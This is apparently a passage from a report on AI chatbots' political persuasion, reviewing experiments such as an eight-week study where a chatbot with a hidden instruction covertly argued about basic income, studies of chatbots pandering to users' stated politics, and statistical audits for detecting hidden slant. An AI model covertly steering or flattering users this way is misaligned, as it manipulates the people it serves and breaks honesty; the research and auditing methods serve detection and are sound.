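The other study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in Nature, covered national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American part, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). They knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The conversations slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate and had a stronger effect on those initially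 opposed. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that a chatbot's factual claims are not always accurate, especially when it supports right-wing positions.

The chatbots were even more persuasive on a less partisan question. A chatbot arguing for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half. But checking facts would not remove the danger. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

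AI's ability to persuade has since grown. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to engage with it. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday may never give it a chance to argue about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how far people would keep up political discussions that take effort with AI outside a survey.

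### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to find out what happens when users choose the subject of conversation. It offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. Users could bring their preferences from another chatbot. The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled in the summer of 2026.

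For the first four weeks, participants used a chatbot that had no instruction about the main topic and earned money for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. This gave them time to get used to it, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade them, and 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but a chatbot openly argued with them once during the final survey.

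The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment from the government to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up naturally in conversations about work, money or AI. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

The chatbot argued against whatever view the participant already held, so it criticised basic income to supporters and defended it to opponents. For the few neutral participants, the researchers chose a side at random. When a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was instructed to "weave in one or two sentences" making its case, at most once per conversation and only if there was a natural opening. A second model checked each mention, and if one in the closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph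 before the user saw it. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about guaranteed incomes, and the researchers combined each person's answers into one score. One question asked about a payment of $1,500 a month. In the last column of the table, support for that payment counts as a vote in favour.

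| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Change in "votes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument, against none | 0.034 | −0.000 to 0.069 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation, against none | 0.358 | 0.305 to 0.412 | 21 percentage points |

On the original five-point answer scale, the covert argument moved people by 0.05 points and the open conversation by 0.49. The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance (p = 0.025), but would be borderline in a two-sided test. The change of one percentage point in votes could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks also showed no clear effect and no sign of one building up.

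### The effect of assignment and the effect of exposure

The figure of 0.034 is the effect of being assigned the slanted chatbot. It compares everyone who had that chatbot with everyone who had the ordinary one, including people to whom the slanted chatbot never mentioned basic income. It therefore estimates what a company's hidden instruction would achieve across all its users, but it understates the effect on a person who does receive the argument.

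Simply comparing people who received the argument with people who didn't would be misleading. Those who received it had talked more about money, work or AI, and might have been changing their minds anyway. Velez and colleagues instead divided the effect of assignment by the amount that assignment raised the share of people who received the argument:

effect of exposure = effect of assignment / increase in share exposed = 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067.

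Their own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068. The chatbot mentioned basic income to 60% of the group at least once, but the share is 51% because the calculation counts only conversations in which it argued the intended side, and only people who answered the final survey. The calculation also assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through those arguments. If more hesitant mentions persuaded people too, 0.068 is too high.

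Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If everyone who received the argument had moved by 0.36 standard deviations, as in the open conversation, the effect of assignment would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18, or about half as large. The further drop from 0.18 to 0.034, which is more than fivefold, must have other causes.

### Why the effect was small

The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, even though the researchers chose the topic to produce them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. The share rose to 60%, which they estimate would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or roughly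 twice per person.

The mentions were also short. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a remark of one or two sentences is unlikely to persuade.

Some of the covert effect may also have worn off before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous 24 hours, the effect of assignment was 0.099 and the estimated effect of exposure was 0.14. For openings within the previous week, the effect of assignment was 0.059. This is only suggestive, because people with recent openings may differ from the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was strongest. If it faded as quickly as in the British experiments, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14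 within a month, which is four times the covert effect of assignment rather than ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

More exposure did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers replayed conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction switched on to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval for the change in persuasion per one-standard-deviation increase in predicted exposure runs from −0.045 to 0.038, so the true increase could be as large as the whole average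 effect.

The chatbot itself could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 participants, one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. During the first four weeks, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to an undetectable 0.03 by the final survey.

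| Experiment | Persuasion | Who chose the subject | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant (Jakesch and colleagues) | Covert | Researchers | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Social media trial (Velez and colleagues) | Covert | Researchers | 0.17 |
| Basic income, eight weeks | Covert | Users | 0.034 |
| Basic income, one conversation | Open | Researchers | 0.36 |

The two covert experiments in which researchers chose the subject gave similar results, even though they used different products and models years apart. Hidden slant can therefore sway people when the conversation is about the slanted subject. In the eight-week test, the slant mostly appeared as passing remarks in conversations about something else.

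### The cost in users' goodwill

Participants noticed something, even though the instruction was restrained. Those who used the slanted chatbot were more inclined than those who used the ordinary one to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.120). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.113. These differences are small, about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. But they are all larger than the 0.034 by which the chatbot changed opinions on basic income.

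Despite their irritation, people sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the chatbot about as much. But they were paid to use it, and paying customers with other chatbots to choose from might have left. This is a bad trade for an owner willing to lose users to gain influence, like the one in the earlier model of Grok, because he risks annoying customers while barely changing their views.

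Arguing harder would persuade users more, but it would also make the slant more noticeable. People who had the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on bias, than people who had chatted about autumn. Velez and colleagues also replayed 437 opening messages and used a reward model to predict which replies users would like. The model scored the covert reply above an openly persuasive one in 67% of cases. A company could make its chatbot raise a subject whether or not it fits, but when Grok did that in May 2025, users noticed within hours.

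### How far the result applies

A real company might achieve even less. Velez and colleagues picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a major election. They also paid people to have ten conversations a week and steered them towards economic topics.

A determined company could do more in other ways. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and kept them mild. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. A company could also give its chatbot slanted sources. The participants in the Velez experiment had used the chatbot for only four weeks and knew they might meet persuasive material, which may have put them on their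 guard. The sample also had a higher share of Democrats and regular voters than the electorate.

A company could slant many subjects at once. How much it would gain depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' platform, 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Few conversations would therefore give a chatbot a chance to promote a candidate.

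Anthropic's broadest category, which covers politics, public policy and social issues, made up 5.75% of conversations. Participants with the slanted chatbot had about 65 conversations each. If 5.75% of those were political, each participant would have three or four, compared with about two that mentioned basic income. A general political slant would also appear in the answer to the user's question rather than in an aside. It could therefore be more effective than the slant tested, though users vary widely around these averages. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

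### Slanted summaries and search answers

Grok and DeepSeek mostly show their slant when someone asks about a political subject. Experiments with summaries and search answers resemble that situation more than the basic income test does, although in both cases the researchers decide what people read.

*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues. They had 1,912 Americans read about two little-known events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a summary that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in neutral, liberal or conservative terms. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and received a score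 from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of the summary produced by the neutral request averaged 3.57. An inherited lean can therefore affect readers slightly even when nobody asks for one. The deliberately liberal summaries moved readers of all political views to the left, but the conservative ones mainly moved people who were already conservative. Karell chose obscure events because he doubted that a summary would change anyone's mind about the September 11 attacks. He suggests that small effects might add up over many uses. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no such build-up, but they were a weak test because there were only about two mentions per person.

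*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested search answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants saw information slanted for or against it, in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either. The experiment compared opposite slants and had no balanced version, so the difference between the groups is likely to be larger than the effect of one slanted search tool compared with a balanced one.

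AI summaries can also remove slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries from web browsers with built-in AI. More than a quarter of the ideologically slanted articles came out more neutral, and neutral articles almost always stayed neutral. But the summaries toned down articles favourable to Republicans much more often than articles critical of them. Someone who read only the summaries would see less slant overall, but the remaining slant would lean further left than in the originals. The study did not test whether readers' opinions changed.

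### Whether a warning helps

Companies and governments often propose disclosure as a remedy for slant, assuming that people who know about the slant will discount it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. The researchers had told the model not to deceive anyone.

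Among the quarter of participants who saw no warning before the conversation, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Another group first read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, and their agreement fell by 0.93 points, 23% less than in the group with no warning. A third group read a similar warning, plus facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. In the transcripts, people who read this last warning wrote more and argued back, which suggests that they had not lost interest.

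The fourth group read only that AI systems may be biased and are not a definitive source of truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no measurable difference between this group and people who saw no warning. A general notice at the bottom of a chatbot's screen would therefore probably do little to counter a slant. To work, a warning has to state which side the chatbot favours, and a company that hides its slant will not disclose that.

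Fisher and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. After the tasks, 54% of the people who had used a slanted model correctly said it was biased, yet it had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who hadn't noticed. But people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias. Those who did may have received more blatant answers or read them more closely, and some may have noticed a slant they agreed with. Only about 100 people noticed, so the study could easily have missed a 28% reduction in the model's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned their warnings at random to far more people, so their evidence is better. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect remained after their strongest warning, so awareness gives only partial protection.

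A warning can also do harm. The chatbot in this experiment had no partisan instruction and presented the consensus among economists, so people who read that it was biased against their party kept more of their misconceptions. A politician who accuses a chatbot of bias can make it less persuasive whether or not the accusation is true.

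## How outsiders can detect a change in slant

A company that hides a slant will not warn its users about it, so outsiders have to find it. They usually see only the chatbot's answers, which vary even when nobody has changed anything. Placing a chatbot on a left-right scale is also difficult because political orientation tests have problems of their own. It is easier to test whether the answers have changed since last month, because any faults in the questions will mostly affect both sets of answers in the same way.

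*Don't Change My View*, by Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, describes a statistical test for changes in a chatbot's slant. The test needs only the chatbot's answers, so it works on models whose makers keep the weights and instructions secret.

### Comparing answers before and after

The auditor starts with a few open questions on a sensitive subject. The paper's political experiment uses five, including "What role do you think government should play in addressing economic inequality?" The auditor asks the chatbot each question several times, saves the answers, and repeats this later, always using the same wording.

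A second model then turns every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as many search systems do with pages. The auditor averages the lists for each date, which gives m₁ and m₂, and compares the averages with the score those systems use to rank pages:

s = (m₁ · m₂) / (|m₁| |m₂|).

This similarity is 1 if the averages point in the same direction. In practice it is a little lower even for an unchanged chatbot, so the auditor uses a permutation test to decide how low is too low. If the chatbot hasn't changed, it makes no difference which answers came from which date. A program therefore shuffles the dates at random among the answers to each question, recalculates the similarity, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity at least as low as the real one. If p is below 0.05, the auditor reports a change.

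Here is a small example with invented numbers. An auditor asks one question four times in May and four times in June. Two numbers describe each answer: how much it discusses individual rights, and how much it discusses tradition. (Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, which have no such tidy meanings.)

| | Four answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| May | (9, 1), (8, 2), (9, 2), (8, 1) | (8.5, 1.5) |
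| June | (6, 4), (7, 5), (6, 5), (7, 4) | (6.5, 4.5) |

The similarity is

s = (8.5 × 6.5 + 1.5 × 4.5) / (√74.5 × √62.5) = 62 / 68.24 = 0.909.

There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four. Only the real division, and the same division with the months swapped, give a similarity as low as 0.909; the next lowest is 0.956. So p = 2/70 = 0.029, and the auditor reports a change. With three answers a month there would be only 20 divisions, and p could not fall below 2/20 = 0.10 however different the answers were, so the auditor has to ask more than a few times.

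### How well the test works

Kröger and Barkett simulated changes by adding a hidden belief to a neutral system prompt. In one experiment the belief was a religious or secular worldview. In another it was sympathy for a conspiracy theory or political scandal, which the model was not to mention openly. They also rewrote Grok 4's published prompt from a conservative Christian viewpoint. To check for false alarms, they compared some batches produced with the same prompt, where any change detected would be an error.

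| Hidden change | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Worldview | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Worldview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory or scandal | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory or scandal | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory or scandal | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
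| Rewritten Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The second experiment is the most impressive because its questions were about general politics and never mentioned the theories. The Grok result is weaker than it looks because all 37 detections involve the same rewritten prompt. The researchers tested the method only on changes to system prompts, so it is unclear how well it detects fine-tuning or a new list of sources.

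A more serious weakness is that the test detects any change in the answers, political or not. Earlier work on the same method found that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. A positive result is therefore a reason to read the answers, or have judges score them for political direction, but it is not yet evidence of slant.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With a significance threshold of 0.05, an auditor who tests an unchanged chatbot every day for 30 days has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.0017 here, brings that chance below 5% but makes small changes harder to detect.

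### Changes that have nothing to do with politics

Chatbots change often, usually without an announcement. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot set-ups from Mistral, Google and Anthropic score the same 40 actions of the last four US administrations twice a day for 30 days before the midterms. The scale ran from −5 (very harmful to the country) to +5 (very beneficial). Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20, most likely because he changed the order of the items each day. An auditor who overlooks details such as item order can mistake their effect for a change in the chatbot.

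Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that left little or no trace on the screen. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Mistral's scores and chat interface changed together in the middle of the month. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally. All three changes could have happened without a political motive, but they show that one person with a fixed list of questions can notice and date a change that the company has not announced.

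News can also shift answers. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes how researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July to November 2024. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". The researchers warn that other factors could explain this. They published their data with *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), so later auditors can compare their own results with it.

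Testers can allow for the effect of news by testing several companies' chatbots on the same dates. If a scandal breaks, the answers of all the chatbots with web search should shift somewhat. If one chatbot's score shifts by 0.8 points while the others shift by 0.2 on average, about 0.6 points need another explanation.

A single overall score can hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained small open models on harmful advice and tested whether they became more self-interested or less willing to accept human control. In a first run covering seven kinds of behaviour, these two shifted most clearly, but the overall score did not move. The same could happen with political slant. xAI's changes in 2025 moved Grok to the right on some subjects and to the left on others, and these shifts would partly cancel out in an average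 score.

Kaplan also recommends comparing two batches of answers from an unchanged model before looking for a change, and stating the smallest shift the test could have detected. Without that figure, "no change" may only mean that the auditor asked too few questions. A model's settings can also hide a change. One of his models seemed unaffected by training on mostly harmful advice when it reasoned before answering, but the effect was clear when reasoning was switched off.

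Finally, the auditor has to test the app people use, since the API can give different answers, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warn. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces for this reason, so he could not control which version of a model answered him.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

A simple audit assumes that everyone gets the same answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested this assumption from 31 October to 3 November 2026 in the real accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. A browser extension sent each election question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

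Asking twice in each setting shows how much answers differ by chance. The difference between a memory-on answer and a memory-off answer was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the judges' scale) larger than the difference between two memory-off answers. The small shift towards users' own parties came from what the answers emphasised, and their sources and tone did not differ substantially. These preliminary results may understate personalisation, because a model often has access to the user's name and rough location even with memory off.

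Auditors should use fresh accounts or temporary chats. Otherwise, the chatbot may remember last month's political questions and adapt its answers to the auditor.

Larger differences appear when users reveal their politics in the conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The scripts differed only in the user's views, which he assigned at random. The user revealed these views in small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the systems' positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and recorded refusals separately.

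GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position on abortion, and its average ranged from 8.40 for liberal users to 4.82 for strong conservatives. Google's open model Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. An auditor who counted refusals as neutral would have given Gemma and Claude the same score and missed that Claude treated users differently.

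The systems flattered users on some topics but not others. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it, and five held to the scientific consensus on climate change. The sixth, Grok 4.3, gave climate sceptics weaker answers. Its answers averaged 6.78 out of 10 for the strongest sceptics and 9.64 when it knew nothing about the user. On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, every system moved towards the user's opinion. Timoneda concludes that the companies' systems can adapt to anyone and that their restraint on politics is a policy. That is plausible, but he tested the systems through their APIs, and he cannot tell from his results whether someone wrote the policy or it emerged in training.

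In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play users with five sets of political views, who argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in open-ended conversations. They found that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. When the researchers then asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to about 60% to 70% of extreme conservatives, compared with more than 85% of centrists and liberals. Its answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good did not vary.

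These figures are probably too high for ordinary use. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling, because their simulated users stated their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. The study also relied on the simulated user to determine when it had won the argument, which is a lenient test of agreement. These large swings are still compatible with the Princeton shift of 0.1 points, because they came from a user arguing for a position in the same conversation, while the Princeton shift came from information stored in ChatGPT's memory about a user.

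A chatbot's answers to an audit can depend on who appears to be asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, the answers hardly changed, as one would expect if the models had already assumed this. The answers changed much more when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore recommend repeating every audit with different stated identities and reporting both the baseline answers and how much they change.

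### Flattery or a push in one direction

Varying the asker also separates a chatbot that flatters each user from one that pushes everyone the same way. Let u be the user's position, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and n the position of the answer. A simple description is

n = a + bu,

where a is the push that everyone gets and b is how far the answer follows the user. The table uses invented values.

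| Chatbot | a | b | Answer to a left-wing user | Answer to an unknown user | Answer to a right-wing user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flatters each user | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pushes right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The flattering chatbot and the balanced one have the same average score. An auditor who tests only as a right-wing user gets 0.5 from both the flattering chatbot and the one that pushes right. An auditor needs at least two identities to distinguish those two, and a third to check whether the flattering chatbot follows both sides equally.

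Real chatbots often adapt to the user and also have a slant of their own. GPT-5.5 shifted its answers on abortion toward users' views, but from a liberal starting point of 6.79. When Bisbee and colleagues asked for news sources, Grok tailored its suggestions to the user but recommended conservative outlets, particularly Fox News, more widely than ChatGPT did.

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times analysis by Burn-Murdoch, found that all the leading chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, Grok draws users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek draw them towards the centre-left. These findings can be consistent with the evidence of flattery, because a chatbot can flatter and moderate at once. In the table, the flattering chatbot gives a user at +1 an answer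 of +0.5, which is more right-wing than what others hear but more moderate than what the user already believes.

The same approach can reveal a change that an average hides. Timoneda ran his abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before he tested Grok 4.3. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions had similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position, it leaned toward the user's side, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer did this for strong liberals, who got averages of 3.9 to 4.7, while strong conservatives got 0.83. Both versions refused most of the time, so some of these figures rest on few answers. Nobody can collect more from Grok 3 because it is no longer available, so auditors need to save answers before they suspect a change.

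### Evidence about intent

The change in Grok fits what Musk has said he wants, but Timoneda notes that it could also be a side effect of other training decisions. An audit cannot show which explanation is right. Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbots even tailored restaurant suggestions, with more vegan and health food for the far left. They suspect that this reflects cultural stereotypes in the training text, and a company seems unlikely to have ordered it. An audit also cannot rule out a slant that appears only on subjects or under conditions the auditor did not test.

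Records from inside a company are better evidence of intent, but the public has them for only some companies.

| Evidence | Where it exists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | xAI and Anthropic, as of July 2025 | Training, filters and any unpublished instructions |
| Published rules for the model | OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution | Whether the model follows them |
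| Dated versions of prompts or rules | xAI's prompts on GitHub, OpenAI's Model Spec | Changes to the model that need no new wording |
| Leaked documents and employees' accounts | xAI, through Business Insider in 2025 | How much the instructions changed the answers |

A prompt with no politics in it, whether leaked or published, does not prove that the chatbot is neutral. The prompt behind Grok's remarks about South Africa never became public, so Kröger and Barkett could not try their test on it. US agencies can ask vendors for their prompts, but that does not make the prompts public.

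Published rules have gaps as well. OpenAI tells its models in its Model Spec not to have an agenda, and Anthropic publishes scores for even-handedness. In July 2026, Timoneda found that neither company explained in its published guidance on politics how a model should treat a user whose politics it has guessed. Employees can fill such gaps, since they may know what a company wanted and what it tried before release. But they see only part of the work and may have grievances.

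Outsiders can also use an audit to check what a company discloses about its system prompt. *Don't Change My View* takes its statistical test from earlier work by Levin and colleagues, who designed it to find out whether a service uses a particular system prompt. An auditor could give the published prompt to the same model through the API and compare the answers with those from the app. A clear difference would show that the published prompt does not fully account for what users get, and would give the auditor a specific question to put to the company. It would not prove deception, because the app may add search, memory or filters.
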